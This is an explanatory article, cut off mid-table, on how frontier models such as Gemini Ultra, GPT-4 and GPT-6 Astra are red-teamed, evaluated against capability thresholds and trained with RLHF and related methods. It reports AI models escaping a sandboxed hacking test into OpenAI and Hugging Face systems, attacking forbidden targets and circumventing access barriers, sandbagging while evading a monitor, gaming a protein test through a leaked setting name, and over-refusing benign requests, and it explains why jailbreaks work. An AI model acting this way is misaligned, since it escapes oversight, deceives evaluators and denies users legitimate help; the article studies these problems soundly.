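# Safety testing and training before a frontier AI model is released, and why selected customers get it first

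## The steps between a trained model and its public release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A company usually spends weeks or months on safety work before releasing such a model to the public. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, has staff and outsiders attack it, fixes the faults they find, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It often then gives selected customers and experts access before everyone else. Google described this sequence for its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all using versions of it in 2026.

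### What pre-training produces

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, and often images and sound, and the model learns to predict what comes next. After each round of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI pre-trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on public internet data and data licensed from other companies, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

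Training a model to predict text does not distinguish useful text from harmful text. A model learns some chemistry by learning to predict chemistry manuals well, and it learns to write abusive forum posts the same way. Developers filter the data, but removing one kind of document leaves most of the problem in place.

A model's abilities are largely a by-product of its training. OpenAI trained an earlier model, GPT-2, only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, but it could also translate, summarise and answer questions to some degree. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes this to the variety of the text, which happened to contain examples of many tasks. Developers therefore have to test a new model to find out what it can do, including whether it has dangerous abilities.

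A model fresh from pre-training is also awkward to use, because it continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. The outside experts who examined GPT-4 found the pre-trained version so hard to work with that OpenAI had them concentrate on others, including an early version trained to follow instructions but with few safety measures. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that this early version produced hate speech and content useful for planning violence when testers probed for them. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.) Making a model helpful does not make it safe, and can make its harmful knowledge easier to access.

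### The main terms

Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model on chosen examples or rewards, to change its behaviour. In the simplest form, people write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. When the developer wants the model to turn down a request, the good answer is a refusal or a safe reply to any harmless part of it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a kind of fine-tuning in which people rank several answers to the same request. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings and score any answer, and then trains the main model to produce answers that score well.

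Both methods change what a model tends to do much more than what it is able to do. OpenAI wrote of GPT-4 that the capabilities of the pre-trained model "remain latent" after fine-tuning. A jailbreak, which is an input designed to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse, can work because the model is still able to give that help.

Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully so that the developer can find and fix the faults. The attackers may be employees, outside specialists or other AI models. A good red-teamer adapts to what the model has just done, instead of using the same questions for every model as in a fixed test.

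In a limited release, a company gives chosen customers, partners or experts access to a model before the general public. At general availability, any ordinary customer can use it. The line between the two can be vague. In 2025, Google was calling Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview" while offering it through AI Studio, its free web tool for developers. Fortune quoted a critic who suspected that Google had not finished its safety testing, but who said it might instead have finished and now be withholding test results until a model was generally available. In that case, a great many people could be using a model before its safety results are published.

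### Google's plan for Gemini Ultra

Google announced the first Gemini models, in three sizes, on 6 December 2023. It added the middle one, Pro, to its chatbot Bard the same day but held back the largest, Ultra. Sundar Pichai, who ran Google, and Demis Hassabis, who ran its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, explained why in a two-sentence plan in *Introducing Gemini* (2023).

Google said it was still "completing extensive trust and safety checks, including red-teaming by trusted external parties" for Ultra, and refining the model with fine-tuning and RLHF. "As part of this process", it would let select customers, developers, partners and safety experts try Ultra and give feedback. It planned to release the model more broadly to developers and business customers early in 2024.

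The steps in those sentences overlap. Checking and refining go on at the same time, and early access is part of the process, so the select customers are also testers. Pichai and Hassabis did not give a pass mark or say what finding would have delayed the launch.

Ultra reached the public on 8 February 2024, nine weeks after the announcement, as part of Gemini Advanced, a $19.99-a-month subscription available in English in more than 150 countries and territories (Hsiao, 2024). In *Bard becomes Gemini*, Sissie Hsiao, the Google executive in charge of the product, wrote that the company had carried out the promised checks, including external red-teaming, and had refined the model further before launch. The February date applies to subscribers, because Ultra was not yet available through Google's developer services when the company updated its technical report for the launch.

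That technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives an idea of how many people were involved:

- Independent outside groups had several weeks with a December 2023 checkpoint, meaning a saved version of the model from that point in its training.
- 164 Google employees in 24 countries, whom the company had trained for the purpose, submitted more than 1,400 queries and conversations.
- Tens of thousands of other employees tried Gemini Advanced within 14 hours of getting access, and produced about 100,000 queries and conversations.
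- A "Priority User Program" collected comments from 120 people outside the company, whom Google described as power users, key influencers and thought-leaders.
- A further 50 power users came through an outside vendor, and a separate group with security backgrounds tried to break the product.

These groups served different purposes. A hundred thousand casual queries are good for finding faults that appear once in a few thousand ordinary uses, but they reveal little about whether a determined specialist could get help with a weapon. Small expert groups are far more useful for that. The 120 priority users came closest to the early access that Pichai and Hassabis had promised, and they were asked to test the chatbot's persona, coding and accuracy as well as its safety.

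### History: GPT-2 in stages, 2019

OpenAI had held back a language model for safety reasons almost five years earlier. It announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest version. The company said it worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse.

The larger versions followed over nine months. Size here means the number of parameters, another word for the weights. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the sizes as 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and about 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI first announced the two smallest as 117 and 345 million.) The largest came out on 5 November, the date of Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

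Bigger models wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI planned to watch what people did with each size before it released the next. It also wanted to give researchers and the public time to adjust. The plan seems to have developed gradually. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI first withheld the full model and adopted the phrase "staged release" only in May. Some AI researchers thought withholding the model was a smart precaution, and others called it a publicity stunt.

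Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger versions under agreements with OpenAI, an early form of limited release, and their results informed the release decision. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI said the small gain from the 774-million version to the full model made it more inclined to release the latter. Researchers at a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute found that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

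OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues had monitored public forums, where they found people discussing misuse but little sign of anyone building tools for it. They acknowledged that governments and skilled criminal groups are much harder to observe, so the finding is weaker evidence about those groups. Even if nobody had misused GPT-2, it would be unclear whether the delay had prevented harm or the model had never been very dangerous.

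The delay was also useful only until someone else published a similar model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other organisations had released larger models.

OpenAI released GPT-2 to everyone in stages, starting with a weak model and following with stronger ones. People downloaded the models as files, so OpenAI could not take them back. Google instead released a single model, Gemini Ultra, to a few people and then to many. It kept the model on its own computers, where it could still change or withdraw it. GPT-2 also had no trained refusals, so OpenAI had to rely almost entirely on the timing of the release to limit harm.

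### History: the months before GPT-4, 2022–2023

By the time of GPT-4, OpenAI's sequence looked much more like Google's. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*). OpenAI says it spent six months of that time on safety research, risk assessment and repeated improvement.

OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. The Financial Times (2023) reported that each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and that most of those it interviewed were paid about $100 an hour. In each round of testing, OpenAI guessed where the worst risks lay, had the experts test those areas, added protections and tested again. It also used their findings to retrain the model. The system card draws on the experience of "launch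 partners" who were building applications with GPT-4, so some companies also had access before the launch.

OpenAI's *GPT-4* (2023) reports that, on the company's internal tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. This is a large improvement, but GPT-3.5 is an older and weaker model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the six months of safety work from GPT-4's general improvement at following its training. OpenAI also acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked on the version it launched.

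According to the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI ran internal adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release. The outside experts had worked with earlier versions, so much of the evidence about GPT-4 did not come from the version that was released. OpenAI also chose how long the pre-release period lasted. Forecasters it consulted had predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the risk of speeding up a race between AI companies, but it still launched in March.

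### The order of the steps, and the loop

Put together, the practice of these companies comes to roughly this order:

1. The developer decides what the model must not do and how to test for it.
2. It trains those limits into the model, with fine-tuning and RLHF.
3. Its own staff, and other AI models, red-team the result.
4. Outside specialists get access and run tests of their own.
5. The developer repairs what the tests found, and tests again.
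6. People with the authority to stop the launch decide whether the model may go out.
7. Selected customers and experts use it in a limited release.
8. The model becomes generally available.

Steps 2 to 5 form a loop that a model may go through many times, and are numbered only for convenience. Google's red-teamers found that early versions of Gemini were vulnerable to simple jailbreaks on subjects such as violence and self-harm, and the company used this finding to strengthen later versions. OpenAI added prompts written by its red-teamers directly to GPT-4's training data. Google continued the practice with *Gemini 2.5* (2025), using failures found by automated red-teaming to improve both the training data and the tests. Developers can also use findings from limited and public releases in this way. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on conversations that users of its earlier products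 had agreed to share.

Alternating between testing and retraining makes test results harder to interpret. Each round of training changes the model slightly, so earlier results apply only approximately to the new version. Fixing one problem can also cause another. An early version of GPT-4 tended to refuse innocent requests, a fault known as over-refusal, so OpenAI had to reward the model for answering safe questions as well as for declining harmful ones.

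If the questions that exposed a fault go into the training data, the model may learn little beyond how to answer those questions, and its score will rise whether or not the fault is fixed. Google therefore kept a separate set of tests for Gemini's release reviews. A group outside the development team usually ran them, the questions stayed out of training, and the developers learned only in general terms what had gone wrong.

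## Deciding what the model must not do and how that will be tested

Before a company can train a model to follow limits, or test whether it does, it has to write the limits down in enough detail that two people reading the same answer would agree on whether the model broke a rule. An aim such as "don't help anyone make a biological weapon" is too vague because it doesn't settle whether the model may explain ordinary microbiology, which would be of some use to a bioterrorist but which students and doctors need explained.

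### Policies and specifications

Companies usually start with content policies, which list the kinds of output the model should not produce. Google's policies cover areas such as child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

A behaviour specification is broader and describes how the model should act. OpenAI's Model Spec, among other things, rules out using the company's products to manipulate political views and sets out principles for dealing with teenagers.

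OpenAI turns these principles into more specific rules for particular users and situations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the company's leading model in September 2026, gives several examples. Users who seem to be under 18 get stricter limits on sexual content and no romantic role-play. Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that look risky. When it works as an agent, carrying out tasks with other software, it needs the user's approval for actions listed in a confirmation policy, such as some purchases.

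The tests then have to cover every policy. Google advises developers to include explicit requests, which openly ask for something prohibited, and implicit ones, which hide it behind politeness, misspellings or an innocent-sounding story. Implicit requests are harder for models to catch.

A model that refused every request would pass a test for harmful answers, so a company also needs to set a limit on over-refusal. OpenAI's biology tests include severe, benign and dual-use requests, the last being those where the same help could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Astra scored 0.998 for safety on severe requests, against 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for not over-refusing benign requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978, so needless refusals roughly doubled, from about 1% to 2%. This is probably a good trade if the severe requests are dangerous enough, but biologists will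 notice that more of their harmless requests are refused.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a company has said will require stronger protections. It applies to the whole model, whereas content policies apply to individual answers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. It covers severe harm, by which OpenAI means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. To qualify, a risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

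Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of risk, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels for the same purpose. It sets them for several types of risk, including misuse and misalignment, which means a model acting against its developers' or users' intentions. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in 2025 because it did not meet the criteria, and now handles it through ordinary policies. Google, however, has since added a level for harmful manipulation.

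Because these definitions are in words and tests produce numbers, OpenAI chooses an "indicative threshold" for each automated test, a score which suggests that the model may have reached the defined capability. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, considers the scores alongside other evidence. A model can pass the threshold without the group concluding that it has the capability.

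### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability test measures the most a model could do for someone trying hard to get its help, while a propensity test measures what the model tends to do when it has the opportunity to misbehave.

OpenAI built a propensity test from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It took the hardest exercises and planted an easier but forbidden target in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, even though it is the better hacker, so the difference seems to lie in its tendencies. OpenAI cautions that this is limited evidence about other situations. In a separate test, Astra met a barrier such as an "access denied" message and tried to get around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

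Propensity tests should use the model as trained for release, because training shapes its tendencies. Capability tests need a helpful-only model, a test version without trained refusals. If a model refuses a question, the testers don't learn whether it knows the answer, and a user with a working jailbreak might still get that answer.

One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that people normally pick up in the laboratory, with an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it refused many questions. When OpenAI counted all refusals and partial answers as successes, the score rose to 90%. Astra's true ability is probably between these two scores, so it is unclear whether Astra reaches the threshold. OpenAI used the higher score as a cautious upper bound.

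Helpful-only models avoid this guesswork, but they do not always score higher. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. OpenAI reported the better result. Under its framework, testers must also use the model's strongest settings and the best available tools. The result is still treated as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the model.

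Capability tests can themselves be dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, in an internal hacking test in 2026, the company's models broke out of their isolated environment while working with reduced safeguards. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers need to isolate such tests much more carefully than ordinary ones.

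Finally, a capability test works only if the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it underperforms without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did.

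### Google's four kinds of evaluation

Google divides its safety evaluations by purpose and by who runs them:

| Evaluation | Who runs it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Development | The team building the model | Repeated tests during training, to compare the model with its launch criteria |
| Assurance | A group outside that team | Standardised tests at major milestones, for release reviews |
| Red-teaming | Specialists in safety, policy, security and other fields | Less structured attacks, to find unexpected weaknesses |
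| External | Independent experts | Tests that the experts can design themselves |

For Gemini's release reviews, Google used assurance evaluations, which are separate tests that it kept out of training. Developers cannot see exactly which answers failed these tests, so they also need tests of their own.

Outsiders often learn little from the published results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives automated development test results as increases or decreases relative to another model. An improvement of a few percentage points is hard to interpret without knowing how often the other model failed. In April 2025, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that Gemini 2.5 Pro had undergone development and assurance evaluations before its release, but Google had not yet published the model card with the results.

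### Astra's biology thresholds

OpenAI used four tests to judge whether Astra had reached High capability in biology. It based most of the indicative thresholds on the 80th percentile of experts' scores, a score that about one in five experts beat.

| Test | Basis of the threshold | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 virologists, about the 80th percentile | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
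| Errors in published lab procedures | 19 scientists, 80th percentile | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 12 scientists, 80th percentile | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

In the last test, the model had to find and correct realistic mistakes that scientists had introduced into procedures they had used themselves. Astra scored 48.44%, well above the threshold even without adjusting for refusals. However, the threshold is the 80th percentile of only 12 experts' scores, which is roughly the third-best score, so a slightly different group could have moved it a lot. Choosing the 80th percentile is also a judgement, because no particular score marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

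Astra passed three of the four thresholds once OpenAI had adjusted for refusals, and the company treated it as High as a precaution.

The tests for Critical capability are more like research problems. One concerns adeno-associated virus, which scientists use to deliver gene therapies. The model has to predict how well altered versions of the virus's shell protein will form a working shell around the genetic material. It receives 5,000 examples with laboratory results, then predicts the results for another 1,100. The score measures how closely the model's ranking matches the laboratory ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

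A simple method using a freely available protein model scores 0.288 on this test. OpenAI set a preliminary threshold of 0.600 after consulting experts inside and outside the company. Astra scored 0.528, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529.

OpenAI introduced three other Critical tests with Astra, and surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the thresholds. Astra scored below the threshold on all three. Its best score on the test about how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI acknowledges that these thresholds are difficult to set and expects to change them. A model that scores just below a threshold could still be unsafe, because a survey can only establish what score would worry experts.

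### Astra's cybersecurity threshold

OpenAI's threshold for Critical cybersecurity capability has no number attached. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks that use them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack against well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

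To assess this, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and operating system and asked it to break into them. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into a browser build after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also found a flaw in the operating system and used it to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

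These results are impressive, but they cover only a browser and an operating system, which are not "many" systems. OpenAI had to generalise from them and its other tests to conclude that Astra was Critical, even though Irregular, an outside laboratory, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This judgement seems sensible, because a company that waited for proof on many critical systems would find out very late whether its model was Critical.

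### What crossing a threshold sets in motion

Under OpenAI's framework, a model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The 2025 framework said OpenAI would halt further development of such a model until it had specified those protections. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the document, pointed out that the framework left the response to Critical capability unspecified.

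OpenAI therefore had to work out much of its response while a possibly Critical model was already in development. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Other work on Astra continued.

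OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, partly because of the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting its framework on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and judged the company's new safeguards sufficient for release.

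### How tests mislead

A test becomes saturated when models get nearly everything right. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a threshold, but not by how much, or whether the next model is more dangerous. Google warns that capable models can score close to 99% on public safety benchmarks. OpenAI has retired the tests it used for High cybersecurity capability because they were saturated, and is considering retiring two of its four tests for High biology capability.

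Contamination means that a model's training data included the test answers, or something close to them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled from training, so its score partly reflected memory.

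OpenAI responded by building a similar test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Contamination had probably inflated the original score, but the new test still supported the conclusion that Astra was much better at hacking.

A company's choice of test questions can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI builds some of its content-policy tests from real conversations that its existing models handled badly. This makes the tests usefully difficult, but a new model that made just as many mistakes in different conversations would appear to have improved. OpenAI also notes that the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

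A test can be misleading if its answer key is unreliable. OpenAI retired a DNA-design test because it compared the model's designs with another program's predictions instead of laboratory results. A model could have scored well by learning to reproduce that program's mistakes.

OpenAI also retired a test in which the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Only one was correct each time, but the model was not supposed to know this. Some intermediate versions of the model worked it out from the name of a software setting, which included the phrase "single_true". OpenAI discovered this by reading transcripts of the models' work; the scores alone would not have revealed it. A model that knows there is one right answer can guess it a fifth of the time without understanding any biology. The released Astra scored 0%, far below the 30% threshold that OpenAI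 had set after surveying 20 experts, so the leak did not make it look dangerous.

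## Training the limits into the model with fine-tuning and RLHF

Once a developer has written down what its model must not do, it has to train the model to follow those limits. Most of the methods in use in 2026 grew out of a three-step recipe: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training a reward model, and using the reward model's scores to train the main model.

OpenAI applied this recipe to GPT-3, its leading language model at the time, to produce the InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the results in unusual detail. InstructGPT is very old by the field's standards, but leading companies now publish much less about their training, so it is still a good way to see how each step works.

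### Imitating good answers

Supervised fine-tuning needs a set of requests with a good answer to each. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write the answers, choosing them partly by testing how well they identified harmful content. The contractors also wrote some of the about 13,000 requests, and the rest came from customers trying earlier models on OpenAI's website.

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that each word of a written answer becomes a little more probable, given the request and the words before it. Pre-training works the same way, but fine-tuning uses a tiny amount of carefully chosen text. If the written answer to a request for bomb-making instructions is a refusal, the model becomes more likely to refuse that request and may become more likely to refuse similar ones.

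OpenAI trained the model on the whole set 16 times. After the first pass, the model was already getting worse at predicting written answers outside the set, which is normally a sign to stop. But human raters preferred models trained for longer, so how well a model predicted a contractor's exact words was evidently not a reliable measure of how well it answered.

Good answers also take a long time to write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that collecting people's judgements about which answer is better is often easier than having experts write examples. And training only on good answers gives the model no information about which bad answers are merely clumsy and which are dangerous.

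### Learning to score answers

For the second step, OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same request. A ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairwise comparisons. The data covered about 33,000 requests.

OpenAI then trained the reward model, which gives each answer a single number, the reward. The method assumes that the difference between two rewards determines how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other:

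P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 makes it 73%, and a difference of 2 makes it 88%. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for each pair is:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected)

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is only 0.13. If it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13, and the training program corrects the weights much more strongly. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to every reward would not change it. To give the rewards a fixed reference point, OpenAI set the average reward of the contractors' own answers to zero.

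Disagreement between people limits how accurate a reward model can be. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted 72% of the preferences of contractors they had learned from, and 70% for other contractors. The drop was small, so the reward models had learned more than the habits of a few individuals.

To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor label each comparison, so it had little information about which cases people disagreed on. Such cases are probably common close to a safety limit, where a precise written policy is most useful.

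### Training towards high scores

In the third step, the model answers one of about 31,000 requests, and the reward model, rather than a person, scores the answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This repeats many times.

The developer doesn't simply maximise the reward. It maximises the average of:

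r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

Here x is the request, y is the answer, and r(x, y) is its reward. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_start(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, which came out of supervised fine-tuning. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

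Without this penalty, training would push the model towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. Rafailov and colleagues explain that a reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and the penalty keeps the main model's answers close to those. The penalty also stops the main model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

Ouyang and colleagues found that this training made the model worse at some standard language tests, an effect that researchers call an alignment tax. Raising β didn't solve the problem. Mixing some ordinary pre-training text into the third step worked much better, although the model still scored lower than GPT-3 on a few tests, including translation.

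### What InstructGPT achieved

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

It was also cheap. Fine-tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-3.

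The safety results were much weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but without that instruction it was no better. When researchers asked for toxic text, it produced more than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that this tendency to follow harmful instructions was perhaps its greatest limitation.

OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, even if a request was potentially harmful, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. RLHF trains a model toward whatever the raters reward, so a limit missing from their instructions will probably be missing from the model too. The raters were also a narrow group, mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia.

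### A worked example

The third step has an exact mathematical solution, if training works perfectly. Rafailov and colleagues give it as:

π(y|x) is proportional to π_start(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Each answer's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the answer's reward, with the results rescaled to add up to 100%.

Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer to a dangerous request 20% of the time and a safe one the other 80%. The reward is −1 for a harmful answer and +1 for a safe one, and β is 0.5.

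| Answer | Starting share | exp(r/β) | Product | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.20 | 0.135 | 0.027 | 0.5% |
| Safe | 0.80 | 7.389 | 5.911 | 99.5% |

The share of harmful answers falls from one in five to about one in 220. It never reaches zero, because the formula multiplies a positive starting share by a positive number.

Now suppose a jailbreak rewords the request so that the starting model would answer harmfully 99% of the time, and the rewards stay the same. The products are 0.134 for harmful answers and 0.074 for safe ones, so the trained model still answers harmfully about 64% of the time.

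With these rewards and this β, training divides the odds of a harmful answer by about 55, whatever the starting odds. Odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 218, which looks very safe, but odds of 99 to 1 become nearly 2 to 1, so a harmful answer is still more likely than a harmless one.

The developer could lower β to 0.2, which would divide the odds by about 22,000 and bring the probability for the jailbroken request down to 0.4%. But this also reduces the penalty for moving toward outputs that the reward model scores unreliably. Larger rewards have the same effect in the formula and the same drawback.

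The example leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- The formula applies to each request separately. If nobody included a jailbreak like this one in training, the result depends on how well the model generalises, about which the formula says nothing.
- A jailbreak can fool the reward model as well, so that harmful answers no longer get −1. The result would then be worse than 64%.
- Developers can add known jailbreaks to the training requests and penalise harmful answers to them more heavily, which would make the result better.
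- Real answers vary in how harmful they are, and real training stops before it reaches the exact solution.
- The formula treats an answer as a single choice, whereas a model writes it one word at a time.

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. This led to a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a developer trains the model directly on people's comparisons, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, without a separate reward model or PPO. They found that DPO worked at least as well as PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

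### Replacing human raters with written principles

Tens of thousands of human ratings are slow to collect, and if the policy changes, developers may have to collect many of them again. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, such ratings also made the assistant evasive, because raters rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. After one objectionable question, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

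Anthropic responded with a method in which people write the principles and a model does the rating. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They then asked the model to criticise its answer according to a written principle and to rewrite the answer in light of the criticism. In one example, the model first suggested an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then criticised this as an invasion of privacy and advised against breaking in.

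The researchers repeated the cycle several times for each request, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the final versions, which replaced the written examples in the first step of RLHF.

The researchers also replaced human ratings for harmlessness with a model's choices. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and another model chose the better one according to a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human ratings for helpfulness, then continued as in ordinary RLHF.

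The "constitution" had only about ten principles, which the researchers admitted choosing in a fairly ad hoc way. Raters still preferred the resulting assistant to those that had learned harmlessness from human feedback. Part of this advantage may come from the rating instructions, because Anthropic told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers and had designed the new method to reduce evasiveness.

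The method also depends on a model's ability to recognise harm. Anthropic tested this with 438 pairs of answers, many chosen to be subtle. Larger models did better, and writing out their reasoning first helped them considerably. They were approaching the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human ratings. But any mistake the rating model makes consistently will enter the training data thousands of times. Bai and colleagues warned that automation could obscure how the decisions are made.

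OpenAI developed a more detailed version of the same idea, called rule-based rewards. It breaks a policy into separate clauses and gives feedback on each one (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). If the policy changes, the developer can edit a clause instead of collecting new ratings.

### Training a model to reason about the policy

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI uses this reasoning in a method called deliberative alignment, which it applied to its o1 and o3 models.

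In the first stage, before reinforcement learning, OpenAI gives a model a request, the relevant safety policy and an instruction to consult it. OpenAI records the model's reasoning and answer, and another model discards examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then fine-tunes on the remaining reasoning and answers but leaves the policy out of the requests, so the model has to learn the policy well enough to apply it from memory.

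This plausibly has an advantage over ordinary RLHF, in which a model must infer the rule from scores alone. A model that has learned the rule itself should handle unfamiliar cases better, but o3 still got some of them badly wrong.

Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two versions of a request for the same technical details, such as the current and wire length, for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise but refused outright when the wording was slightly more suspicious. The model was judging the request's apparent intent, which anyone can disguise, even though the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

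### Safe completions

OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5 so that it depended on the safety of the answer instead. In the fine-tuning stage, the model learns to choose between answering fully, giving only general information that is safe to share, and refusing with an explanation and some alternatives. The reinforcement learning stage then uses two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and multiplies them:

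reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness score also gives credit for useful alternatives and clear explanations of a refusal. Some made-up scores for a dangerous request illustrate how this works:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
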